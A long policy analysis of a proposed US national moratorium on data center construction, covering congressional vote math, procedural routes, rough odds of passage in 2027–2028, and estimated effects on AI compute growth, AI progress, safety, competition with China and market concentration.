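These figures assume 260 House Democrats, a Senate caucus of 56 and no absences. Actual support is between the two extremes. Most members have never had to take a position on a moratorium, and more of them would probably vote for one if their leaders asked.

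House Democrats could pass a moratorium without Republican votes even if 42 of their members, about one in six, voted against it. In the old House, 46 of 214 Democrats voted for BAAJA. If the same share of the new caucus, 56 Democrats, opposed a moratorium, it would fall 14 votes short. Opposition would probably be wider, because many Democrats who disliked BAAJA, including Jeffries, have not endorsed a moratorium either.

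Cloture in the Senate requires three-fifths of all seats, or 60 votes, so an absent senator has the same effect as a no vote. John Fetterman and Martin Heinrich have both argued against a moratorium. Without them, the Democratic caucus has at most 54 votes, so supporters would need six Republicans instead of four.

Democrats could abolish the 60-vote requirement, since a simple majority can change how the Senate applies its rules. But several Democratic senators have opposed this in the past, and Democrats would have little reason to do it for a bill that Trump could veto.

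### Jeffries, McGovern and the House floor

As Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries would decide whether a moratorium came to a vote. McGovern could help him arrange a vote but could not easily force one.

The Rules Committee normally has nine members from the majority and four from the minority, whatever the balance in the full House. Under Democratic Party rules, a Democratic Speaker nominates all nine majority members, including the chair. Democrats adopted this system in the 1970s, after a long period in which the Speaker did not choose the committee's members. Howard Smith, a Virginia segregationist who chaired the committee from 1955 to 1967, held up civil rights bills by refusing to call meetings. To get around him, Speaker Sam Rayburn had to ask the House to enlarge the committee in 1961, and the House agreed by only 217 votes to 212.

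McGovern would have a harder task than Smith, who only wanted to stop bills. Even if McGovern and his committee defied Jeffries and sent a moratorium to the floor, the full House would still have to adopt the special rule. Democrats who vote with their leaders on procedure would reject it, and Jeffries could replace McGovern.

McGovern could do much more if Jeffries agreed, or at least didn't object. If Pallone's committee approved a bill on electricity costs, McGovern's committee could write a special rule that allowed Ocasio-Cortez to offer a moratorium amendment, with an hour of debate. The House would vote on the amendment separately, and the electricity bill could go ahead even if the amendment failed. A special rule can also add an amendment to a bill automatically when the House adopts the rule, so that members never vote on the amendment alone. Leaders sometimes do this for late changes,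 but a moratorium is too controversial to pass that way.

Jeffries might allow a vote on an amendment he expected to fail, as a concession to progressives. But the vote could make members from competitive districts choose between voters who dislike data centers and unions whose members build them. Democrats gained at least 45 seats in November, mostly from Republicans, and a Speaker usually tries to spare members in seats like these a vote on a bill that can't become law.

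At the November press conference, McGovern called for "an immediate change to the status quo," the Times Republican reported. He does not appear to have said how he would use the Rules Committee to achieve that. His record as chair from 2019 to 2023 suggests that he would work with the leadership.

The known supporters could instead start a discharge petition, but they would need about 199 more signatures, mostly from Democrats willing to bypass Jeffries at the start of his speakership.

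### Democratic leaders, opponents and unions

Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, both avoided endorsing a moratorium in the summer, and neither appears to have changed position since. On 30 June Jeffries said he had not discussed the idea with Pallone. "That's certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment," he told Siegel and Portuondo. "At this moment" leaves him room to change his mind, though he may just have been cautious.

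Schumer was clearer on 14 July. According to Siegel, he told union leaders at an event on Capitol Hill that the Democratic caucus wanted data centers to pay their fair share and promote healthy communities, "but we have not said ..." As majority leader, Schumer would have to give up days of Senate floor time to a moratorium, which he would be unlikely to do for a bill that divided his own members.

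Kathy Castor, who would probably lead Pallone's energy subcommittee, said in July that she understood why he wanted a halt but did not support one. "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now,'" she told Siegel. Heinrich objected in August that data centers would move to places with weaker standards, while Fetterman's objection in March was about China. An argument that persuades one of them may not persuade the others. For instance, a halt with exceptions for good projects might win over Castor but would do little to address Fetterman's concern.

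Other Democrats are worried about data centers but haven't joined either side. Sen. Tim Kaine of Virginia expressed concern about data center growth and utility costs when Trump signed BAAJA, according to *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Supporters of a moratorium would need nearly all such senators, but these senators could address utility costs in many other ways without stopping construction. Virginia is also the country's largest data center market, so it has more of the industry to lose than any other state.

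The progressives have tried to make a pause sound less drastic. "This doesn't mean we're anti-innovation," Frost told Portuondo in March, when the idea was still unpopular in both parties. Since the midterms, Sanders has argued that most Americans want a moratorium, Newsweek reported. Even if he is right, voters who favor a pause may not agree with his conditions for ending it, which members of Congress would have to defend.

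The building trades unions represent the electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers who build data centers. It isn't clear whether their national federation has taken a formal position on the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, but the unions have a reason to oppose it, since it would stop work their members are already doing. The bill promises union jobs at data centers built after the halt, but no one can say when those jobs would start.

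That promise could still help in a bargain. If the sponsors exempted projects that were under way and had union labor agreements, they would remove the most immediate objection. They would also let a lot of construction continue and give nonunion builders an incentive to sign agreements quickly to qualify.

### Republicans and the populist right

On 11 November Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (2026). His spokesperson said it should last until Congress passed "a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases." Hawley would therefore end the moratorium once Congress passed a law on electricity rates, even if it had not regulated AI or protected jobs. His condition is close to Pallone's but far from Sanders's, so counting Sanders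 and Hawley as two votes for the same bill is optimistic.

No other Republican senator appears to have joined Hawley, and some of the likelier candidates lost their seats in the election. Roger Marshall of Kansas had said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums. Jon Husted of Ohio had led the Senate push for the Ratepayer Protection Act, though that bill included no moratorium. Susan Collins of Maine often voted with Democrats. Democrats won all three seats (Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026)). This helps a moratorium overall, but supporters now have to find the four or more Republicans they need in a smaller and probably more conservative group.

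The more common Republican position is to regulate costs and let companies build. Sen. Katie Britt of Alabama rejected a national moratorium in September but wanted Congress to write Trump's ratepayer pledge into law, according to Everett (2026), in *Britt*. In the House, Brett Guthrie has taken the same position. House Republicans had trouble agreeing even on a mild bill. In early September, Roll Call's *GOP consensus elusive on timing, scope of data centers bill* (2026) described them as divided over how far to go and when to act, but less than two weeks later they passed the Ratepayer Protection Act almost unanimously.

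Outside Congress, some well-known figures on the right have turned against the industry. Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Republicans on 11 November that they had made an "underappreciated mistake" by letting the left take over the issue. He accused technology companies of trying to jam whatever they wanted "down our throats". Symons wrote that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was spending about three-quarters of his time fighting data centers and AI.

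Neither man endorsed a federal halt in his remarks. They might still make it safer for a Republican to support one, because a senator who fears a primary challenge could point to Bannon. Roberts seemed more interested in using the anger against Democrats in 2028. That goal gives Republicans a reason to attack the industry but not to help a Democratic Congress pass a bill, because the issue would be less useful in the campaign if it were solved.

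Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for Senate in Michigan, backed a moratorium but lost, the Washington Examiner reported. It's hard to tell whether the position hurt him, because the year was so bad for his party, but his defeat gives other Republicans little encouragement to take it.

### Trump's position and the override

Trump has consistently supported data centers and criticized attempts to stop them. In July he condemned New York's pause and accused Hochul of acting for political reasons (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). In August Gov. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, paused new projects to check that they complied with the rules, and Trump called the pause "a mistake." On 31 August he wrote that communities should "let Data Reign" unless they wanted to be "backwards and poor," according to ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026).

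The midterms don't seem to have changed the president's mind. After the election he warned that China would take any data center the United States didn't want, Symons reported. He does not appear to have explicitly threatened to veto a national moratorium, probably because Congress has never been close to sending him one. But he objected to a Republican governor's pause in one state, so he would almost certainly veto a national one.

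Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto and nobody was absent, supporters would need 30 House Republicans, about one in six, and 11 Republican senators, one in four. Each Democrat who voted no would add one to the number of Republicans needed, so if 20 House Democrats defected, supporters would need 50 House Republicans.

In January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's veto of a bill to help pay for a water pipeline in Colorado, which both chambers had passed without opposition. The vote was 248 to 177, with about 35 Republicans joining the Democrats. In the new House, 35 Republicans would be just enough for an override if no Democrat defected. But the pipeline was a local project that their whole party had recently supported, and to override a veto of a moratorium they would have to reject one of Trump's main economic policies. The Senate would still need 11 more votes.

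### Budget reconciliation

Reconciliation is a procedure for bills that change federal spending, taxes or the debt limit. The Senate limits debate on these bills to 20 hours, so supporters don't need cloture to reach a final vote. Democrats would first need both chambers to pass a budget resolution, which does not go to the president. They could then pass the bill itself with 51 senators, but not with 50, because Vice President JD Vance breaks ties.

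The main limit on using budget reconciliation is the Byrd rule, which lets any senator object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. A construction ban would reduce tax receipts, but that wouldn't be its purpose, so the Senate parliamentarian would almost certainly advise that it broke the rule. In 2021 the parliamentarian rejected a $15 minimum wage even though the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that it would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years.

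Republicans ran into a related problem with AI policy in 2025. The House version of Trump's large tax and spending bill included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, not on construction. Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group, noted that some of the provision's language would probably have applied only to data centers. Senate Republicans rewrote the provision as a condition on federal broadband money to satisfy the Byrd rule, but the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1.

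Democrats could try something similar by taxing new data centers instead of banning them. A tax of $1 million per MW would comply with the rule fairly easily because it would raise significant revenue. But it would add only $1 billion to the tens of billions that a 1 GW AI campus costs with its chips, so most companies would pay it. A tax high enough to stop all construction would raise almost nothing, and opponents could argue that revenue was not its purpose.

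Reconciliation is better suited to ending tax breaks. In September Hawley introduced the No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act, which would deny large technology companies special tax breaks for building in low-income communities. A reconciliation bill could include a measure like that.

For a halt to become law this way, Democrats would need a favorable ruling from the parliamentarian, Trump's signature and the votes of at least 51 senators for what would effectively be a prohibitive tax. Because the procedure avoids the 60-vote requirement but not the veto, Democrats will have little use for it before 2029, when a president of their own party might sign the bill.

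### A must-pass bill

Supporters could also attach a moratorium to a bill that Congress feels it has to pass. The usual choices are the yearly spending bills and the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and has become law every year for more than six decades.

In late 2025, Republicans tried to add their ban on state AI laws to the defense bill. Trump supported the idea, but members of both parties objected, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit," according to 960 The Patriot's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium*. Republicans dropped the ban from the bill, which Hawley welcomed. The ban had the support of the president and the House leadership, so a construction halt that has neither would have a much worse chance.

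One advantage of the defense bill for a president's opponents is that Congress has overridden a veto of it before. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, partly because it would rename military bases that honored Confederates. The House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. But those majorities wanted a defense bill and already broadly agreed on its contents. If Trump vetoed one because of a moratorium, it would be much easier for members to delete the moratorium and pass the rest again than to override him.

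Attaching a halt to a must-pass bill would work only if Jeffries and Schumer both insisted on it, 60 senators accepted the whole package, and Trump wanted the rest of the bill more than he disliked the halt. Democrats would also have to be willing to let the bill fail. That is imaginable for a one-year limit on public land, but not for a national halt, at least while the party's leaders don't support one.

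### A narrower halt

A bill closer to Hawley's idea has a better chance of winning Republican votes. It could pause only the largest new data centers, let existing construction finish, and end once Congress or federal regulators had protected households from higher electricity bills. It could also exempt projects that proved they wouldn't raise anyone's electricity bill, as Raphael Warnock has proposed for Georgia.

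Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would first have to accept a halt that did nothing about AI itself. They might, on the grounds that any pause slows the buildout. Even with Hawley's vote, supporters would need at least three more Republicans in the Senate, or five if Fetterman and Heinrich withheld their support. Richard Blumenthal, who wrote the GRID Act with Hawley, has not publicly called for a total moratorium either, according to Newsweek.

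BAAJA has made this bargain harder to strike because its charge on large data centers lets Republicans say that Congress has already dealt with electricity costs. Supporters of a pause could reply that the charge does nothing about market prices, but that argument is more complicated to explain to voters.

Trump would be the largest obstacle here too, though his administration is more flexible about costs than about construction. Newsweek reported that he said he would have signed the Ratepayer Protection Act. In August Vance said companies "have to build the power plants along with the data centers" and should put power back into the grid. A law requiring this of every large new data center might stop some projects for years, because gas turbines are hard to get. It would be milder than the GRID Act and could plausibly attract both Hawley and members who want cheaper power.

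For that to happen, Trump would have to turn Vance's remark into a legal requirement that technology companies would resist. A requirement that was easier to meet would be less like a moratorium.

### The likeliest outcomes in 2027 and 2028

Most published forecasts point toward federal rules or state action, not a national halt. Siegel thought in July that aggressive regulation was unlikely to become law under divided government. Justin Teresi, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, expected state and local powers over permits and zoning to remain the "backbone" of temporary moratoriums (Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026), in *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*). But Tim Profeta of Duke University told Edwards that he "would not be surprised" if new Democratic leaders stopped development while they weighed the issues, though he expected them to look for ways to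 let responsible projects proceed.

None of these forecasts includes a probability. The rough odds below cover the whole 120th Congress and are based on the vote counts and positions above.

1. Hearings on data centers are almost certain, because Pallone could call them himself as chair and has already said what he wants to ask.
2. A hearing devoted at least partly to the moratorium bill is likely, at perhaps 65 percent. Pallone has endorsed the idea and Ocasio-Cortez sits on his committee. He might still avoid one if he thought it would hurt his negotiations over federal rules.
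3. A new law on data centers' costs or disclosures has perhaps a 35 percent chance. Both parties want credit for lower bills, and Jason Williamson, who runs an AI startup, told Newsweek that Republicans "absolutely" need some wins over the next two years. But BAAJA has already taken care of the easiest part, and Democrats will want stricter terms than Trump may accept.
4. A House floor vote on a national moratorium has about a 25 percent chance, most likely on an amendment. McGovern could arrange it at little cost if Jeffries agreed. Jeffries would be more willing if Republicans started to compete for the issue before the 2028 election.
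5. A temporary spending restriction that stops some data centers on federal land is somewhat less likely, at around 15 percent. Trump could accept one without slowing most construction, but Democrats have to want it more than their other demands.
6. House passage of a national halt has about a 5 percent chance. It would require Jeffries to change his position and keep at least five-sixths of his caucus together, and he would be asking them to take a difficult vote for a bill that would then probably die in the Senate.
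7. An enacted national halt has a chance of well under 1 percent. It would take four or more Republican senators even if every Democrat agreed, and then Trump's signature or 11 Republican senators and 30 House Republicans willing to override him. The most plausible way there is for Trump himself to change his mind, perhaps after a blackout that the public blamed on data centers or a disaster caused by AI. Even then, he would be more likely to pause certain sites or models than to stop construction across the country.

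## What each measure would do to the AI compute buildout

The measures most likely to pass in 2027 would do little to slow the AI buildout, while the moratorium bill would immediately stop most of it. How much a halt would matter depends on how much compute (the computing capacity to train and run AI models) companies already have and how fast they are adding to it.

### Capacity, growth and spending in 2026

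No official count of AI data center capacity in the United States appears to exist. The best substitute comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of large AI sites from satellite images and permits. Its data cover 99 sites, most of them American, with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW including cooling. About 20 GW is therefore a reasonable figure for the United States, although it includes a few foreign sites and leaves out smaller American ones.

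Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that data centers of every kind would use 6.7 to 12 percent of US electricity by 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026).

The power that AI data centers need has roughly doubled every year, as Ostrovsky wrote in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), and American sites could need 100 GW by the end of the decade. They need 20 GW now, so they could reach 100 GW at the end of 2030 even if growth slowed to an average of about 1.5 times a year.

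Computing capacity grows faster than power use because newer chips do more work with each watt. The world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes a surge in 2023, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Since 2024, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will gradually slow to match it.

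The United States has received 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and China about 10 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, put the American share at 78 percent for the first half of 2026.

The capacity under construction is harder to measure. The AIAIAI.FYI map, which uses Epoch AI's data, showed 76 large AI sites operating and 20 under construction on 18 November, but many of the operating sites are still growing. Building times allow a rough estimate. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies take about 2.3 years to build a data center after breaking ground, and other developers take about 2.7. If American capacity grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, it will reach about 50 GW in 2.3 years,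 so roughly 30 GW should be under construction now. Some companies build much faster. xAI got a 140 MW site running in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimated that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion. He expected capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to exceed $800 billion in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure. Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November 2026. That sum would build about 22 GW at $41 billion per GW, but it will support less construction because much of it is rent, which also covers electricity and the owners' profits.

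Forecasts of how much capacity this spending will produce vary widely. BloombergNEF expects 118 GW of American data centers of every kind in 2030, 52 percent more than it forecast in December 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh assumed that developers would complete 183 GW by 2032, or more than 20 GW a year. BloombergNEF's figure looks more realistic because, by the firm's estimate, the power grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a year.

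### One campus under five measures

Suppose a company owns a 1 GW AI campus on private land with a grid connection. The campus has 300 MW running, 300 MW half built and 400 MW planned.

| Measure | 300 MW running | 300 MW half built | 400 MW planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium bill | Keeps running, probably without newer chips | Stops at once | Cannot start |
| GRID Act | Can stay on the grid for up to ten years | Probably needs its own power, unless it opens within 180 days | Needs its own power |
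| GRID Savings Act | No change | Probably no change | Owner pays up front for grid upgrades |
| Public-land rider | No change | No change | No change |
| BAAJA (already law) | No change | Little change | May get power sooner, but pays for upgrades |

Under the moratorium bill, the campus would stay at 300 MW. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the buildings and power equipment for 300 MW cost about $3.9 billion and the computers another $8.4 billion. If work on the buildings and power equipment for the unfinished halls was half done, the owner would have about $2 billion tied up in them. If it had also bought the computers, it would struggle to use them, because the bill would bar it from upgrading its running halls or exporting the hardware to nearly any country.

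The GRID Act would let the owner finish the campus if it could find up to 700 MW of off-grid power. The owner might argue that the half-built halls belong to a data center that is already operating, but it could not count on winning. Gas turbines are the obvious choice for off-grid power. Developers have announced 124 GW of on-site gas plants, according to BloombergNEF, but only 56 percent of that capacity has a target date. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes many such projects as still in their early stages. An AI data center's demand for power also swings quickly, and a small private plant has more trouble keeping up than a whole grid does.

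The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its value. At that rate, waiting two years for turbines to supply power would cost the owner about $3 billion on the half-built halls alone.

The same estimate suggests that the GRID Savings Act would hardly discourage anyone. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply that power infrastructure accounts for about $0.8 billion of the 400 MW expansion's $16.4 billion total cost. Even if the act doubled the power infrastructure cost, the owner would gain overall if paying it opened the halls six months sooner. The act might speed up the buildout, because data centers that agreed to limit their power use could connect earlier. Ostrovsky cited an estimate that the grid would have 76 GW to spare if data centers partly shut down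 at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent. But the technical problems are significant, or more operators would already be doing this.

A rider on the Interior Department's spending bill would not affect this campus. If the 400 MW expansion were on public land and still needed a lease, the rider would delay it until Congress stopped renewing the ban.

BAAJA's effect is harder to assess because it depends on what other companies build. Once built, a new power line might let the owner open the last 400 MW a year or two sooner. If BAAJA eventually let the grid connect 12 GW of data centers a year instead of 10 (an invented figure), it would add 10 GW nationally over five years. The GRID Act would have the opposite effect, because on-site plants would have to replace nearly all the capacity that the grid would otherwise have connected.

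### A simple model of a national halt

If capacity would normally grow by a factor of *g* each year, a complete halt of *T* years leaves it at 1/*g*^*T* of its trend. For example, if capacity grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, 20 GW would become 45 GW in two years. A two-year halt would leave it at 20 GW, or 44 percent of the trend.

| Growth without a halt | After a one-year halt | After a two-year halt |
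|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 67% of trend | 44% of trend |
| 2.5 times a year | 40% of trend | 16% of trend |

The slower rate is roughly how fast power would need to grow for the United States to reach 100 GW by the end of 2030. The faster one is the recent growth rate of the computing power of new chips. Both may be wrong, but at either rate even a short halt would have a large effect.

If growth resumed at the old rate afterward, capacity would stay *T* years behind its old trend. In practice, companies would probably catch up somewhat, since they would have had time to arrange power and sites. But contractors would have lost workers to other jobs, and some lenders would be wary of financing a project that Congress might stop again.

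The model also assumes that construction stops at once, as it would under the moratorium bill. If Congress added a union-friendly exemption for sites already under construction, as New York's legislature wanted to do in its own bill, most of the capacity due to open before 2029 could still open. A one-year halt on new projects starting in mid-2027 would have almost no effect on compute until late 2029, so the moratorium could mostly affect the next president's term.

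The model also leaves out that companies would rush to finish work while Congress debated the bill, and that owners would install chips in any hall that had power.

Companies could also get more computing out of the machines they already have. The sites Epoch AI tracks draw 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If owners raised the average from 70 to 90 percent and computing rose in proportion, the gain would equal about three months of growth at 2.5 times a year.

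Replacing old chips would help much more if the courts allowed it, but Van Nieuwerburgh noted that many older buildings would need extensive refitting to handle modern AI racks.

Finally, the model covers only the United States. Without an export ban, American companies could put their new chips in other countries. An export ban would slow the growth of foreign capacity too, bringing the bill's effect much closer to a worldwide halt.

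### How far less compute would slow AI itself

AI developers make progress by using more chips and by finding better methods and data, which let them achieve the same result with fewer chips. A construction halt would stop most of the growth in the number of chips, but researchers could keep improving their methods and data.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that the training compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. At that rate, software makes each chip about three times as useful every year. If more and better chips also raise computing capacity 2.5 times a year, a company's "effective" compute grows 7.5 times a year. With no new chips, it would still triple each year, and the company would need about 22 months to make the gains that now take 12.

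These estimates are uncertain. In one article, Epoch AI estimated the yearly gain from software as severalfold, possibly even tenfold, but warned that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. A direct experiment gave a lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained very small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 1.9 times a year. Some methods work better at larger scale, so the experiment may understate the gains at the leading companies.

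Software progress needs chips because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Ostrovsky wrote that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, modeled software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, if research compute stayed flat for a year instead of growing 2.5-fold, software progress would be about a third slower by the end of the year.

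A one-year halt would leave AI about seven or eight months behind where it would otherwise have been. This estimate uses software gains of 1.9 to 3 times a year and assumes that each developer's compute stops growing.

The leading developers could get more compute without building anything. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. If one of them doubled its share by outbidding other customers, it would gain as much compute as from nine months of normal growth. They could not all do this, but the richest could escape most of the effects of a short halt.

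In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on how well the company's models predict unseen text after the first stage of training (pretraining) but before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, found that the models' prediction error had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times faster. This acceleration might seem to show that compute matters less than it used to.

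The cause of the recent acceleration in AI research is unclear. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought that a very large part of it came from getting more from each unit of compute. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offered the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a stock of underused compute all at once. If gw is right, some of the jump came from data centers that OpenAI's suppliers had already built, and a halt would make such jumps rarer.

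Prediction error also misses much of what makes models useful. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same error but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Mowshowitz pointed out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Developers can evidently improve models a lot without better pretraining, but they were adding chips throughout those years, and reinforcement learning uses chips too.

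Evidence from Anthropic has the same limitation. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) notes that progress there has roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, and METR thought AI was the main cause. This counts against the view that extra research labor is useless without faster growth in compute. But Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is roughly quadrupling each year (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Nobody has seen what happens to a leading developer when its compute stops growing, and Davidson still thought compute could become a bottleneck later.

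A halt might do extra damage if the best new methods only help in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) judged this effect real but probably small, based on a guess about how companies measure their progress.

### Whether a halt would buy time for safety

The safety case for a halt has three premises:

1. AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it.
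2. Stopping construction would slow it down.
3. Congress and the companies would use the extra time to make AI safer.

Senior people at the leading companies accept something close to the first. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that because of uncertainties about alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), the world must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. Pachocki said that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh the disadvantage of showing OpenAI's data to competitors.

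The second premise is true, but the effect would be modest at first. A delay of seven or eight months is useful if Congress is about to pass a good law. But if AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies, a halt starting in 2028 might come too late to prevent the developments that worry Kaplan, because the companies could work toward them with the chips they already had.

The third premise is the weakest. The moratorium bill doesn't fund safety research or give Congress a deadline, and Congress could spend the whole moratorium arguing about union jobs and the distribution of AI companies' wealth. Safety researchers would also have to compete with everyone else for the compute they need to test models and monitor how people use them. Companies that want to build might lobby for safety rules, as the sponsors presumably hope, but they would have at least as much reason to campaign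 for repeal.

When the halt ends, regulators could also face a sudden jump in AI capabilities instead of steady growth. If chipmakers kept producing during the halt and companies stored the chips, a great deal of compute could come online within months. Congress could prevent this by letting construction resume in stages, but the current bill has no such provision.

Some researchers want to limit how companies use compute instead of how much they build. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts the share of its compute used to make models more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent, and uses 51 percent to serve customers. If compute otherwise grew 2.5-fold a year, this would reduce the compute for that research by the same amount as a construction halt of about 16 months. It would also take effect at once, and no one would have to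 abandon a half-built campus.

Checking that companies comply with this measure is far harder than checking a construction halt. Dean and Larsen conceded that their basic method was not robust enough against cheating, though they thought extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

Pachocki has proposed another approach, in which each company would set limits based on prediction error and other measurements, and not cross one until it got better at understanding and monitoring its models. Lorica reported that Anthropic had raised two problems. Companies that could not improve pretraining might rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own risks, or they might spend the time finding better training methods. The second problem also applies to a construction halt, because companies that couldn't buy more chips would put more effort into using their existing chips well.

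### Whether China would take the lead

Opponents of a halt are broadly right that a country's strength in AI depends largely on its compute, and that a halt would freeze America's compute while China's kept growing. They also argue that China would eventually pull ahead, but that depends on how long the halt lasted and how fast China could add chips.

If installed compute is divided in the same way as new compute since 2022, the United States has about 7.2 times as much as China. If American compute stopped growing and China's grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, China would catch up in a little over two years. With growth by a factor of 1.5 each year, it would take almost five years.

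China would have trouble keeping up the faster pace. 何 reported that it has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, partly because it relies on weaker chips. Epoch AI has estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions.

The best reply to the China argument is therefore that the American lead is large enough to survive a one-year halt. This is a good reply in general, but supporters of this bill cannot fully rely on it, because the bill's open-ended halt could easily last long enough for China to catch up. They would be in a much stronger position if the bill limited the halt to a year, or let it end early if China's compute passed some threshold.

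A related objection is that companies would build elsewhere. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* says chipmakers are producing at close to their maximum, so moving data centers to another country affects where chips go more than how many are made. Without the export ban, a halt would probably send many chips to Europe, the Gulf or Southeast Asia. The world's compute would fall by less than America's, but not every chip would be installed quickly, because other countries also have to build sites and power plants.

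This would undermine the safety case, because developers could train the same models abroad. It could also create new risks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. American inspectors would also have less access to foreign sites.

The bill includes an export ban to keep the buildout from moving abroad, but the ban might have a large gap. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips into finished parts, and many of these chips never need to enter the United States. The ban would have to cover them to be effective, and the Commerce Department can control some foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Covering them would help Chinese chipmakers gain customers among America's allies, while leaving them out could allow much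 of the buildout to continue abroad. Supporters have to accept one of these outcomes unless other countries agree to a halt of their own.

### Whether a halt would favor companies that already have capacity

A halt would make existing data centers scarcer and therefore more valuable. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They could raise their prices without worrying that a new competitor would build data centers in the United States.

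A halt would hurt newcomers, whose sites are mostly still plans, much more than companies with sites already running. BloombergNEF found that companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest American projects, with a combined 87 GW. It expects Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon to have 57 GW of American data centers by 2035, compared with 138 GW for everyone else. Some of that 138 GW will go to the big four, because they lease buildings from other developers and fill them with their own chips.

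AI developers that rent most of their computers would also suffer. Anthropic's suppliers, for example, could not deliver capacity that depended on unfinished data centers. Google would be in a better position because it develops leading models and owns a great deal of compute. The halt could thus strengthen some of the large technology companies that Sanders intends it to check.

Supporters can reply that an unrestricted buildout has not spread compute around either. The five companies' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, during record construction. This suggests that more building won't solve the problem by itself, but it doesn't show that a halt would be better. A halt would keep out new entrants, which would probably make the concentration harder to reverse. Congress could reduce the damage by taxing the extra profits or requiring large owners to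 rent out compute on equal terms, but the bill includes neither measure.

The GRID Act and the GRID Savings Act would also favor wealthier companies, though to a lesser degree. Under the GRID Act, companies that could afford their own power plants would keep building while others waited. Under the GRID Savings Act, an owner might have to come up with several hundred million dollars before its site earned anything, which would be easy for Microsoft but could stop a first-time developer.
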